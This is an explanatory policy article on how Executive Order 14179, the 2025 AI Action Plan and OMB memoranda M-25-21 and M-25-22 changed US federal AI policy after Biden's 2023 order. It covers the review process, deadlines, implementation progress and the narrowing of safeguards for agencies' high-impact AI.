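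No section of Executive Order 14179 revokes anything, but the order is easily mistaken for the one that revoked Executive Order 14110, partly because of its own wording. In section 1, as printed in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump wrote that the order "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". Section 5, titled "Implementation of Order Revocation", refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", so it treats the revocation as already complete. It then directs officials to review what agencies did under that order. Executive Order 14179 also lacks Trump's standard formula for revoking orders, which appears in Executive Order 14148 ("are hereby revoked") and in the July 2025 order that ended Biden's infrastructure order. Route Fifty's *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025) more accurately described Executive Order 14179 as setting up a process for revoking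 actions taken under Biden's order.

The White House has also wrongly attributed the revocation to Executive Order 14179. Its fact sheet of 23 January 2025 stated that "today's executive order" revoked the Biden AI order. In December 2025, Trump wrote in *Executive Order 14365* (2025), which targets state AI laws, that he had "revoked my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry" pursuant to Executive Order 14179. He may have meant Biden's AI policies in general, but most readers would take this as a reference to the 2023 order.

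His administration has been more careful in its formal notices. The March 2025 letter and both renewals of the cyber emergency name Executive Order 14148 as the revoking order, and the editors of the U.S. Code cite the exact item, section 2(ggg). NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a web page that once introduced the agency's work under Executive Order 14110, now gives little more than the dates the order was issued and rescinded, the latter being 20 January 2025.

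AI companies' reporting duties under Executive Order 14110 ended on Monday, three days before the administration stated any AI policy of its own. Until that Thursday, agencies had only the general instructions in section 3 of Executive Order 14148 on what to do with more than a year of work on AI.

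## What Executive Order 14179 ordered

Trump gave agencies more specific instructions in Executive Order 14179, which he signed on 23 January 2025. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) fills less than two pages of the Federal Register, compared with 36 for Biden's order. Trump directed executive branch officials to produce an AI action plan within 180 days, review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order, and revise two OMB memoranda within 60 days.

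### Purpose, policy and definition

In section 1, Trump credited American success in AI to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit. He wrote that to stay ahead, the country must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". This resembles the party platform's complaint about "Radical Leftwing ideas". But Trump did not define ideological bias, explain how to measure it or tell anyone to remove it. He gave the idea some practical effect in July 2025, though only for government purchases, by signing Executive Order 14319. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that this order bars agencies from buying large language models, the systems behind chatbots, unless they meet principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

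Section 2, a single sentence, makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It has more practical effect than section 1 because officials had to write the plan, revise the memoranda and judge Biden-era work by this policy. Section 2 does not mention ideological bias, so bias was not strictly one of the criteria, though an official could have argued that biased AI harms human flourishing.

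Dominance is a loose standard for judging documents. The Energy Department's tools for checking whether AI models could produce nuclear or biological threats might create extra work for developers, but they also protect national security, which is one of the policy's aims. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether they were an obstacle. Biden had also written that he wanted the United States to lead in AI, and some of his order's tasks, such as training AI researchers and giving them computing power, fit Trump's policy unchanged.

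In section 3, Trump kept the statutory definition of AI that Biden had used, which Neil Chilson had criticized as too broad. The definition covers any "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people set.

### How the review was meant to work

In Section 5(a), Trump assigned the ordered review to his assistant for science and technology, his special advisor for AI and crypto, and his national security advisor. In January 2025 these were Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Michael Waltz, according to *White House Orders Muscular AI Policy*. Crouse (2025) reported in *White House Rescinds Biden AI Plan, Unveils Trump's AI Action Initiatives* that Marco Rubio held Waltz's post by July.

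The three officials, working with whichever agency heads they considered relevant, had to immediately review all policies, directives, regulations, orders and other actions taken under the 2023 order. They had to identify any that "are or may be" inconsistent with the dominance policy or obstacles to it. The head of the responsible agency then had to suspend, revise or rescind each one, or propose doing so. If the agency could not finish the change immediately, Kratsios and the agency head had to grant whatever exemptions the existing document allowed in the meantime.

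The three officials could therefore flag a document, but the agency had to change it. Anything they did not flag stayed in effect. In IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, predicted that much of the completed work would probably stay in place unless agencies tried to replace it. An entry added in June 2026 to the OECD.AI Policy Navigator, an international database of AI policies, is wrong on both points when it describes Executive Order 14179 as immediately revoking the 2023 order "and all actions taken under it".

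The scope of the review depended on which actions counted as "pursuant to" the 2023 order. Actions clearly counted where Biden had named an official and a product, as with the Labor Department's best practices for employers. Work that came before his order fell outside the review. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, nine months before Biden signed the order, so on a plain reading the review covered the later supplement on generative AI but not the framework.

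Documents with more than one legal basis are harder to classify. The proposed BIS reporting rule cited the Defense Production Act as well as Biden's 2023 order. The order only encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider using its existing powers over competition and consumer protection, so the commission could have attributed any resulting action to its own statute. Trump did not explain how to treat such cases. Reviewers could have kept to the tasks Biden assigned or added any document that cited his order, depending on how long a list they wanted.

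The words "may be" let officials flag a document without finding that it was an obstacle, and almost any advice to companies about AI might slow someone down. Agency heads had to act on flagged documents only "as appropriate". They could make a small revision or, in principle, no change at all, though few would have wanted to defend a Biden-era document to the president who appointed them.

Executive Order 14179 uses the phrase "consistent with applicable law" three times, twice in section 5(a) and once in section 6. The wording is standard in executive orders, but it affects how quickly agencies could withdraw each document. The Labor Department could withdraw guidance in a day. The Health Department could not withdraw its final rule on AI in health software that quickly, which is why section 5(a) also lets agencies "propose" a change.

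Vought (2025) wrote in a footnote to *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, the memorandum that replaced M-24-10, that the AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue the new memorandum. OMB director Russell Vought could therefore rewrite the government's rules for its own use of AI, but he could not simply abolish them.

The provision on exemptions let officials grant only those that a document already authorized. Biden's order, for example, told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities, and it let the department exempt companies from those rules. A final rule with the same clause would have let the department exempt companies while it worked on repeal. Officials could not grant exemptions from a binding document that lacked such a clause, and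 voluntary guidance did not require any.

The review overlapped with a broader one that Trump had ordered three days earlier in Executive Order 14148. Executive Order 14179 does not mention the earlier review. Agencies had good reason to follow the newer order, because it dealt only with AI and gave them a standard to apply.

### Duties and deadlines

Trump set a 60-day deadline for the memoranda and a 180-day deadline for the action plan. Counted from 23 January 2025, these fell on 24 March and 22 July.

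| Duty | Responsible officials | Deadline | Date met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit an AI action plan to the president (section 4) | The three officials, in coordination with OMB, other White House advisers and agency heads | 22 July 2025 | Published 23 July 2025 |
| Review all actions taken under the 2023 order (section 5(a)) | The three officials, with relevant agency heads | Start immediately; no end date | No completion date announced |
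| Identify actions that are or may be obstacles (section 5(a)) | The three officials, with relevant agency heads | None | No known public list |
| Suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to (section 5(a)) | Agency heads | None | Varies by document |
| Grant available exemptions until a change is final (section 5(a)) | The science and technology assistant and agency heads | "Promptly" | No known public account |
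| Revise M-24-10, on agencies' use of AI (section 5(b)) | OMB director, with the science and technology assistant | 24 March 2025 | 3 April 2025, as M-25-21 |
| Revise M-24-18, on agencies' purchases of AI (section 5(b)) | OMB director, with the science and technology assistant | 24 March 2025 | 3 April 2025, as M-25-22 |

OMB was ten days late with both memoranda. Trump had asked it only to revise them "as necessary", but OMB replaced both completely. Vought's memorandum on the use of AI "rescinds and replaces" the Biden version, and the one on purchasing uses the same phrase, according to AGORA's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)*, an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents.

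The three officials had to submit the action plan to Trump by 22 July. The White House published it on 23 July, but they may have met the deadline by submitting it to him earlier. Section 6 gives no one outside the government a right to enforce the order, so neither date had legal consequences.

The order's 180-day deadline applies only to the action plan. Some accounts also apply it to the review, including one from the Council on Foreign Relations, which wrote that Trump had ordered a "180-day review" of actions under the 2023 order.

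### What the order left out

Executive Order 14179 does not require anything of companies. It does not replace the reports that the largest AI developers had to give the government until 20 January, require safety tests, or direct any agency to keep examining new models. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in it, and "safe" appears only in the title of Biden's order.

Despite these omissions, the three officials could still propose testing or reporting in the action plan if they thought it would help keep the United States ahead. But the order did not ask them to consider either, and it gave agencies nothing to replace the reports in the meantime. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government access to some advanced models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that some of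 the tasks in Executive Order 14409 are similar to those in the 2023 order.

### The White House fact sheet

In a fact sheet issued with the order, the White House claimed that Biden had created "unnecessarily burdensome requirements for companies developing and deploying AI". Section 4.2 of Biden's 2023 order did put requirements on developers, but the fact sheet gave no cost figure and did not name a company that had suffered. The claim is weaker for companies that deploy AI, because a hospital or bank that only used a finished AI product had nothing to report under section 4.2.

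The best support for the claim about deployment is section 4.3 of Biden's order, which covered critical infrastructure such as power grids. Biden told the Homeland Security Department to add AI guidance to its safety guidelines for infrastructure operators, and told agencies to then take steps toward making all or part of those guidelines mandatory. This could have bound many companies that use AI, but only after agencies took further regulatory action.

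The White House also claimed that Biden had imposed "government control over AI development and deployment". "Control" is too strong, because his order required companies to report to the government but not to get its permission. He was interested in going further, though, and asked the homeland security secretary to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" AI models that might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, including possible requirements for safety evaluations. He also asked the Commerce Department for regulatory recommendations on powerful models whose weights anyone can download. Both were requests for advice, though a critic could fairly call them preparations for control.

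AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies Trump's order as applying primarily to the government rather than the private sector, and AGORA classifies Biden's 2023 order the same way.

The fact sheet mistakenly claimed that Trump's order revoked Biden's, and it was also imprecise about what Trump's order required. It said agencies had to revise or rescind all actions that were inconsistent with American leadership in AI. This omitted the order's lower standard for flagging an action, which was that it "may be" inconsistent, and the words "as appropriate", which gave agencies some choice about what to do next.

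The White House presented Executive Order 14179 as building on Trump's first-term AI orders from 2019 and 2020. The order cites neither of them, but both are still in force. GAO found that agencies had continuing duties under each, such as prioritizing AI research under the 2019 order.

### Whether the results were published

Trump did not require the three officials to publish the results of the review or report them to him. As of December 2026, the White House does not appear to have released a list of the actions they examined or flagged, or that agencies rescinded as a result.

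The administration did publish the memoranda and the plan. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, published by the law firm Wiley on 8 April 2025, called the two memoranda the order's "first public deliverables". In September, GAO's history of federal AI policy listed the memoranda and the action plan as products of the order but did not mention any findings from the review.

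GAO also searched Executive Order 14179 for current government-wide requirements. It found 94 in laws, orders and guidance as of July 2025, but none in this order. GAO counted only requirements with work still due, so it may have left out the review because it considered the review finished or because the review had no required product. White House officials at OMB and at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which led work on the action plan, declined to meet GAO's auditors, though the science office sent written comments. The three officials may well have kept an internal list.

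Without a public list, outsiders have to trace the 2023 order's products one at a time. Even when an agency clearly withdrew a document, it can be hard to tell whether the reason was this review, Trump's separate instruction to end DEI programs, or new leaders who disliked the document anyway.

The action plan recommended that the Office of Science and Technology Policy ask the public which federal regulations hinder AI and work with agencies to remove them, according to *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings. This new search covered federal regulations in general, including many unrelated to Biden's order, so it does not show that the first review had failed.

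## The AI Action Plan that followed

On 23 July 2025 the White House published the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered six months earlier. The plan widened the search for federal rules to remove, extending it far beyond the work done under the 2023 order. It also adopted several of that order's aims, including testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, but did not require AI companies to report anything.

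### How officials made the plan

On 6 February 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public for ideas for the plan. The *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which the National Science Foundation published on OSTP's behalf, said that Biden's order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate in AI". It invited comments on any AI topic, and its list of examples included "risks" and "technical and safety standards", which Trump had not mentioned in Executive Order 14179.

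Anyone could submit up to 15 pages by 15 March. Six days after the deadline, the law firm Mintz (2025) put the number of submissions at 8,755. NITRD, the federal coordination office that collected them, later posted 10,068, even after removing duplicates and irrelevant submissions, so Mintz's count was probably incomplete.

Most submissions came from individuals worried about copyright. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, used AI to sort the responses for *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). It attributed 9,313 to individuals and 721 to organizations. Of the individual responses, about 95% concerned AI and copyright, and more than 90% were very short.

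Some commenters made recommendations that would have restored parts of the 2023 order. They wanted the government to require safety testing of frontier models (the most advanced ones) or to make cloud companies verify the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing power. Both ideas resemble section 4.2 of the order, but the plan includes neither.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the plan with comments from 755 organizations. It found that the plan reflected their calls for AI training, data centers and energy, but left out copyright, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, which were among their most common priorities. The White House made "woke AI" a priority, though few of the organizations had.

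Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, the three officials responsible for the plan under Executive Order 14179, signed the plan's introduction. On the day of its release, Trump also signed executive orders on data center permits, exports of American AI and ideological bias in the AI that agencies buy. Those orders bind agencies, whereas the plan is only advisory, as IAPP pointed out.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has 23 pages of text in three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Each of its 30 headings has a list of "Recommended Policy Actions". Many of these name a lead agency, but they have no due dates, unlike many of the tasks in Biden's order.

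### Federal rules, the FTC and the states

The AI Action Plan states on page 3 that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This charge is milder than the one in the January 2025 fact sheet and easier to defend, because it concerns what the order might have led to.

The AI Action Plan recommended that OMB work with all agencies to revise or repeal regulations, memoranda, guidance, policy statements and interagency agreements that "unnecessarily" hinder AI. Unlike the January review, this one could cover documents of any age, including Biden-era guidance that agencies had issued on their own initiative. Its standard was stricter, though, because it omitted the January order's words "may be".

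On 26 September 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public about obstructive federal rules, as the plan had recommended. The administration then coordinated reforms through OMB's regulatory agenda for that fall, according to OSTP's *Trump Administration Science & Technology Highlights* (2026). In his January testimony to a House subcommittee, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, Kratsios (2026) described the work as continuing and did not name any rule that an agency had repealed as a result.

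The recommendation on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was more surprising because the FTC is an independent regulator. The AI Action Plan (pp. 3–4) called for a review of every FTC investigation begun under the previous administration, to ensure that none relied on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also called for a review of all the commission's final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, regardless of date, and for efforts to change or cancel any that were too burdensome. It did not define "unduly" or name anyone to lead the review.

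An FTC order usually binds one company that the commission has accused of breaking the law, so cancelling the order would free that company from its obligations under it. The plan could not cancel an order by itself. IAPP noted that changing a consent order is complex and must involve a court.

The AI Action Plan also tried to discourage state regulation of AI. It said that AI-related federal money should not go to states with "burdensome" AI laws, but that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" ones. OMB was to help agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funds, and limit the funds if those rules might make them less effective. The Federal Communications Commission was to examine whether state AI laws interfered with its duties. Congress had recently declined to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, and IAPP considered these recommendations the closest the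 administration could come to one without legislation.

Trump strengthened this part of the plan in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, which set up a process for identifying state laws to challenge and linked that process to federal grants. The following month, the Justice Department created a task force to challenge such laws in court. In March 2026, the administration asked Congress to pass a law overriding some of them.

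On page 4, the AI Action Plan recommended that the government contract only with large language model developers who keep their systems "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". This applied the party platform's complaint about ideology to purchasing, where the government can set terms without regulating what companies sell to everyone else. Executive Order 14319 made the recommendation binding on agencies, and in December OMB told them how to carry out the order.

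On the same page, the plan recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The January review had probably not covered that framework.

### What the plan kept from 2023

The White House kept much of Biden's concern about national security. The AI Action Plan warned on page 22 that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", naming cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Biden had used similar dangers to define a dual-use foundation model. The plan recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, work with developers to evaluate frontier models for these risks.

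Biden's definition also covered models that might evade human control through deception. Page 22 of the AI Action Plan does not mention this danger, but the plan acknowledges a related problem on pages 9 and 10: developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behavior hard to predict. The plan recommends a research program, led by the Defense Department's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (understanding how models work internally), control of AI systems, and robustness against attack. It justifies the research mainly by the needs of defense and national security, where unpredictable systems are hard to use.

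The plan's section on evaluations (p. 10) is also closer to Biden's approach than its opening attack on regulation suggests. The plan calls for NIST to publish guidelines to help agencies test AI systems, and for regulators to explore, over time, using such tests when they apply existing law.

On page 19, the AI Action Plan recommends that NIST work with industry on standards for teams that respond when AI systems fail or come under attack. It also recommends changing the government's cybersecurity playbooks so that agencies' security chiefs consult their chief AI officers, a post that dates from the 2023 order.

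The 2025 plan goes further than Biden did on biosecurity. Some companies make synthetic DNA and RNA to order, and a customer could in principle order part of a dangerous virus. Biden had told OSTP to write a framework for screening orders, and told agencies that fund life-sciences research to make its use a condition of their grants. Suppliers could show compliance by attesting to it. Page 23 of the plan calls for screening and customer checks at every institution that receives federal money for scientific research, with enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

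The table compares four provisions of the 2023 order with the closest parts of the plan.

| Subject | 2023 order | Its effect | AI Action Plan | Its effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous frontier models | Developers report training plans, security measures and red-team results (section 4.2) | Bound companies | CAISI evaluates models in partnership with developers (p. 22) | Only recommends; companies have no duty to take part |
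| Synthetic DNA and RNA | OSTP writes a screening framework, and agencies make it a condition of life-sciences grants (section 4.4) | Instructed agencies, which could bind grant recipients | Screening at all institutions with federal research funding, with enforcement (p. 23) | Only recommends; would bind recipients if agencies adopted it |
| AI in critical infrastructure | Homeland Security adds AI to its safety guidelines, and agencies take steps to make them mandatory (section 4.3) | Instructed agencies; could later have bound operators | Homeland Security issues guidance and sets up a center for sharing threat information (p. 18) | Only recommends; operators have no new duty |
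| Bias in the government's AI | OMB requires agencies to test for discriminatory effects where AI affects people's rights (section 10.1) | Instructed agencies | Agencies buy language models only from developers who keep them free of ideological bias (p. 4) | Only recommends; a separate order bound agencies |

Unlike the 2023 order, the plan includes no guidance for landlords and employers on discrimination. Its section on workers (pages 6 and 7) covers training and research on how AI affects jobs, but not how employers use AI to hire or monitor staff. Before the release, dozens of privacy and AI safety groups that expected to dislike the plan signed a rival "People's AI Action Plan," according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*.

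### What agencies had done by August 2026

Kratsios expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. They have taken longer. The most detailed independent count is the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which audits public evidence up to 27 August 2026. The audit divides the plan into 103 recommendations, while the White House counts "over 90" policy actions.

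| Status on 27 August 2026 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Complete | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |
| Total | 103 |

Agencies had therefore made visible progress on about two-thirds of the recommendations but finished only 7%. A recommendation counted as "complete" once an agency had produced the public document or program the plan asked for, whether or not this achieved anything. Agencies may have done some of the work on the 33 unverifiable recommendations in secret. The Wilson Center found the most progress on recommendations that an agency could satisfy by publishing something, and less on those that required construction, money from Congress or agreements with others.

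Official accounts have been less precise. Kratsios told the House subcommittee in January 2026 that the administration had "moved from strategy to execution", and gave examples but no count of finished recommendations. At an earlier hearing, printed as the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2026), he agreed that the executive branch could do only so much without Congress. Senator Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin objected at the same hearing that the administration had cancelled more than $800 million in National Science Foundation grants. The cancellations matter because the plan gives the foundation a large share of the research and training work.

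Several aims that the plan shares with the 2023 order have advanced. CAISI has published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and it worked with its British counterpart on a preliminary assessment of a third, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center could not tell from public evidence how agencies use the findings. The program that gives researchers computing power began as a pilot under Biden. It has supported more than 600 research teams, up from about 150 in October 2024.

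The plan has been a weaker guide to how the White House handles security problems in the newest models. Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, a July 2026 article for the regulatory news service MLex, that the administration's approach had veered from the plan and left markets uncertain. Trump had signed a separate order on frontier models in June, and another followed in September.

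Work on biosecurity has moved more slowly. The Wilson Center found no new government-wide screening framework with the enforcement the plan called for, and no OSTP system for DNA suppliers to warn each other about suspicious customers. Recipients of federal life-sciences funding are still subject to the 2024 framework, which OSTP wrote because Biden's now-revoked order required it.

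## The rules for federal agencies' own use of AI

On 3 April 2025 OMB replaced both of Biden's memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI. The new memoranda kept much of the old system, including chief AI officers, public inventories and safety checks for risky uses. But they removed or weakened several protections for individuals, among them the duty to tell people when AI had led to a decision against them.

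Biden's 2023 order set broad aims for the government's AI, and memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned those aims into jobs, deadlines and required documents. Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, calls such memoranda "intermediate instruments". M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (OMB, 2024), covered agencies' use of AI, and M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (OMB, 2024), covered their purchases of it. M-25-21 replaced the first, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (OMB, 2025), replaced the second.

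All four memoranda apply to nearly the whole executive branch, including the independent regulators that Biden's order had left out. They do not apply to AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the safeguards. The two memoranda on using AI state that they create no rights for the public, so a person treated unfairly because of an agency's software has to rely on other laws in court.

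### Who is responsible

M-24-10 gave every agency 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer. Large agencies also had to set up a governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair. M-25-21 set the same requirements, though agencies could keep their existing officers and boards.

The chief AI officer's job changed somewhat. In 2024 OMB gave the officers a long list of risk-management duties and told them to promote equity and inclusion in their agencies' AI governance. Vought shortened the list and wanted the officers to "champion" their agencies' AI goals. He no longer required equity officials on the boards but kept the places for officials responsible for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

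M-25-21 also moved decisions about risk down the hierarchy. Agencies must let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" assess and accept the risk of a particular use. This should speed up approvals, and the official who signs is likely to know the program well but may also be under pressure to get the system running.

### From two risk categories to one

The strictest rules in M-24-10 applied to "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. AI was rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision that significantly affected a specific person's or organization's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to important services. It was safety-impacting if its output could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Some systems, such as software that diagnoses patients, were both.

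M-25-21 merged the two into "high-impact AI". The new category covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government services
- human health and safety
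- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, such as classified information

Apart from climate and the environment, which Vought left out, this is close to the old definitions combined.

The lists of uses that OMB presumes to be risky changed more. M-24-10 had 28 entries in two lists, and M-25-21 has 15 in one. OMB merged some entries and dropped others, including protecting the integrity of elections, detecting student cheating, reading people's emotions and recommending who should have custody of a child. The entry on employment now covers only federal jobs. An agency must still treat an unlisted use as high-impact if the use meets the general definition. If the agency decides that the use does not meet it, the agency does not have to write down why.

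Vought also changed what triggers the presumption. Under M-24-10, a listed use was presumed risky if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Under M-25-21, the AI's output must be a principal basis for the decision, a condition already in the definition of high-impact AI. An agency that uses AI as one input among several can therefore more easily conclude that the rules do not apply.

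Both memoranda let an agency overcome the presumption, but M-24-10 made this harder. Only the chief AI officer could do it, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, another "appropriate agency official" can make the decision, with written notice to the chief AI officer, who can overrule it.

### What agencies must do

M-24-10 had nine minimum practices for all rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, and six more for rights-impacting AI alone. M-25-21 has seven for all high-impact AI. The table combines some of the 2024 practices to make them easier to compare with the 2025 ones.

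| Practice | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test in a real-world context; do not use the AI if tests fail to show that it works and that risks are under control | Test against expected real-world outcomes and plan how to reduce risks | Kept |
| Impact assessment | Document purpose, data, benefits and risks, with special attention to underserved communities | Document purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights; an official signs to accept the risk | Kept |
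| Independent review | A reviewer outside the development team checks that benefits outweigh risks | A reviewer outside the development team notes concerns for the official accepting the risk | Narrowed |
| Monitoring | Continuous, with human review and new tests at least once a year | Testing and periodic human review "where feasible", with no minimum frequency | Narrowed |
| Staff training | Periodic and specific to the system | Same | Kept |
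| Human oversight | Identify decisions that AI may not make without extra human oversight | Provide oversight suitable for high-impact uses | Kept |
| Appeal | Human review and possible remedy, where practicable; rights-impacting AI only | Human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate; all high-impact AI | Kept |
| Consultation | Consult affected communities; rights-impacting AI only | Give users and the public a way to send feedback, where appropriate | Narrowed |
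| General notice | Plain-language entry in the public inventory, and notice to people using the service | Public inventory only | Narrowed |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Tell the person affected; rights-impacting AI only | No requirement | Dropped |
| Checks for discrimination | Test for disparities between demographic groups, reduce harmful ones, and stop if unlawful discrimination remains; rights-impacting AI only | Describe any data on protected groups, plan for unlawful discrimination, and monitor for violations of civil rights law | Narrowed |
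| Opting out | Offer a human alternative, where practicable; rights-impacting AI only | No requirement, except in some pilots | Dropped |

M-25-21 keeps the impact assessment but weakens it somewhat. In 2024 OMB told agencies not to use an AI system if its benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" its risks. M-25-21 does not require that comparison. Agencies must still stop using high-impact AI if they cannot properly reduce its risks, but the official who accepts the remaining risk has more discretion over how much to accept.

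The new memorandum is stricter in a few places. Each assessment must now include costs and expected savings, and a named official must sign it. The right to appeal also extends to uses that were previously classed only as safety-impacting, although the phrase "when appropriate" gives agencies considerable discretion.

### Waivers and pilots

Under both memoranda, a chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system only if following it would, on balance, put people's safety or rights in more danger, or would obstruct the agency's most important work to an unacceptable degree. The officer must justify each waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and review it every year. The officer cannot delegate the power to grant waivers, and the agency must normally publish a summary of each one.

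M-25-21 added an exemption for pilot programs. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must approve and track it. People affected should be able to choose whether to take part "when possible", and the agency must apply the minimum practices "where practicable". M-24-10 encouraged pilots as a last stage of testing but did not exempt them when they affected real decisions.

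The exemption has a sensible purpose, because an agency may need to try a system on real cases to assess it properly. But Vought did not define "limited", and a six-month trial in one state could affect many thousands of people.

### An example: software that flags benefit fraud

An agency might use software to score disability claims for likely fraud and suspend payment on those with the highest scores. Under M-24-10, this software would be presumed rights-impacting because the memo's list of such uses included detecting fraudulent use of government services. The agency would have to assess the software's data and test the software under realistic conditions. It would also have to check whether the software wrongly flagged some demographic groups more often than others, and whether a seemingly neutral fact, such as an address, served as a proxy for race.

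The agency would not have to consult the people it was investigating, but OMB told such agencies to consider consulting civil society groups or academics. Once the software was in use, the agency would have to review it at least once a year. If the software led the agency to treat a claim as fraudulent, the agency would have to tell the claimant that AI was involved, explain any right to appeal, and provide contact information. It could delay this notice during an active criminal investigation. The claimant could not opt out of the software, because M-24-10 exempted systems used only to detect fraud from the opt-out requirement.

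Under M-25-21, fraud detection is still on the list, and this software would be high-impact because its scores determine whose payments stop. The agency would still have to test it, assess its impact, train staff and, when appropriate, give claimants a chance to appeal. It would have to watch for violations of civil rights law, but M-25-21 does not specifically require it to compare error rates between groups. The agency would not have to tell claimants that software had flagged them.

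The missing notice also makes an appeal less useful. Other laws may require the agency to tell a claimant that it has stopped payment and why. But a claimant who does not know about the software is unlikely to ask whether its data were wrong or whether it makes this mistake often.

If the software only ranked claims and an investigator decided which payments to stop, the agency would probably have had to presume under M-24-10 that the software was rights-impacting, because the ranking would significantly influence whom the investigator examined. Under M-25-21, the agency could conclude that the investigator's own findings were the principal basis for the decision and that the minimum practices did not apply. The chief AI officer could have reached the same conclusion under M-24-10, but only after a risk assessment.

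### Buying AI

Agencies buy much of their AI from companies, so they often need contracts that give them the information required for testing and impact assessments. M-24-18 and M-25-22 both tell agencies to state in requests for bids, where practicable, whether they expect to use the AI for something risky. Both require contracts that let the agency test and monitor the product, where possible with data the vendor has not seen. They also restrict companies from training commercial AI on agency data without permission, and include measures to keep agencies from depending on one supplier.

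M-25-22 left out several of the 2024 requirements:

- Where appropriate, vendors had to provide the results of tests for discrimination.
- To the greatest extent practicable, contracts had to require vendors to report serious AI incidents, generally within 72 hours.
- Vendors had to help agencies notify people about adverse decisions and handle appeals, if the agency needed their help.
- Vendors of general-purpose generative AI had to document their red-teaming, make realistic synthetic images and audio identifiable, and take steps to prevent harmful output.

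OMB replaced some of this detail with a general rule that contracts must ensure compliance with the minimum practices in M-25-21. It also set a policy of buying American AI where the law allows, and encouraged agencies to require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features to a product.

Most of M-24-18 applied only briefly. Its rules for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI applied from 1 December 2024, but its general rules covered only contracts put out for bid on or after 23 March 2025, eleven days before OMB rescinded it. M-25-22 applied to requests for bids issued from 30 September 2025. For almost six months, agencies could therefore request bids on AI without following either memorandum's general contract rules.

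### The deadline of April 2026

The gap was longer for the minimum practices. Agencies had to follow those in M-24-10 from 1 December 2024, unless OMB granted an extension of up to a year for a particular use. Vought rescinded the memorandum four months after that date. Agencies then had a year to show that they were following the new risk management practices, according to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards*.

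Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document how they applied the minimum practices to each high-impact use and to safely stop any use that did not comply. They also had to publish summaries of their waivers and of their decisions that uses presumed to be high-impact were not, or state that they had none.

M-25-21 relies mainly on agencies to judge their own compliance. They report their findings to OMB in yearly inventories, in periodic reviews or on request, and the memorandum does not provide for an outside audit. An agency can also comply by obtaining a waiver, so the number of compliant uses is a poor measure of how many people have full protections.

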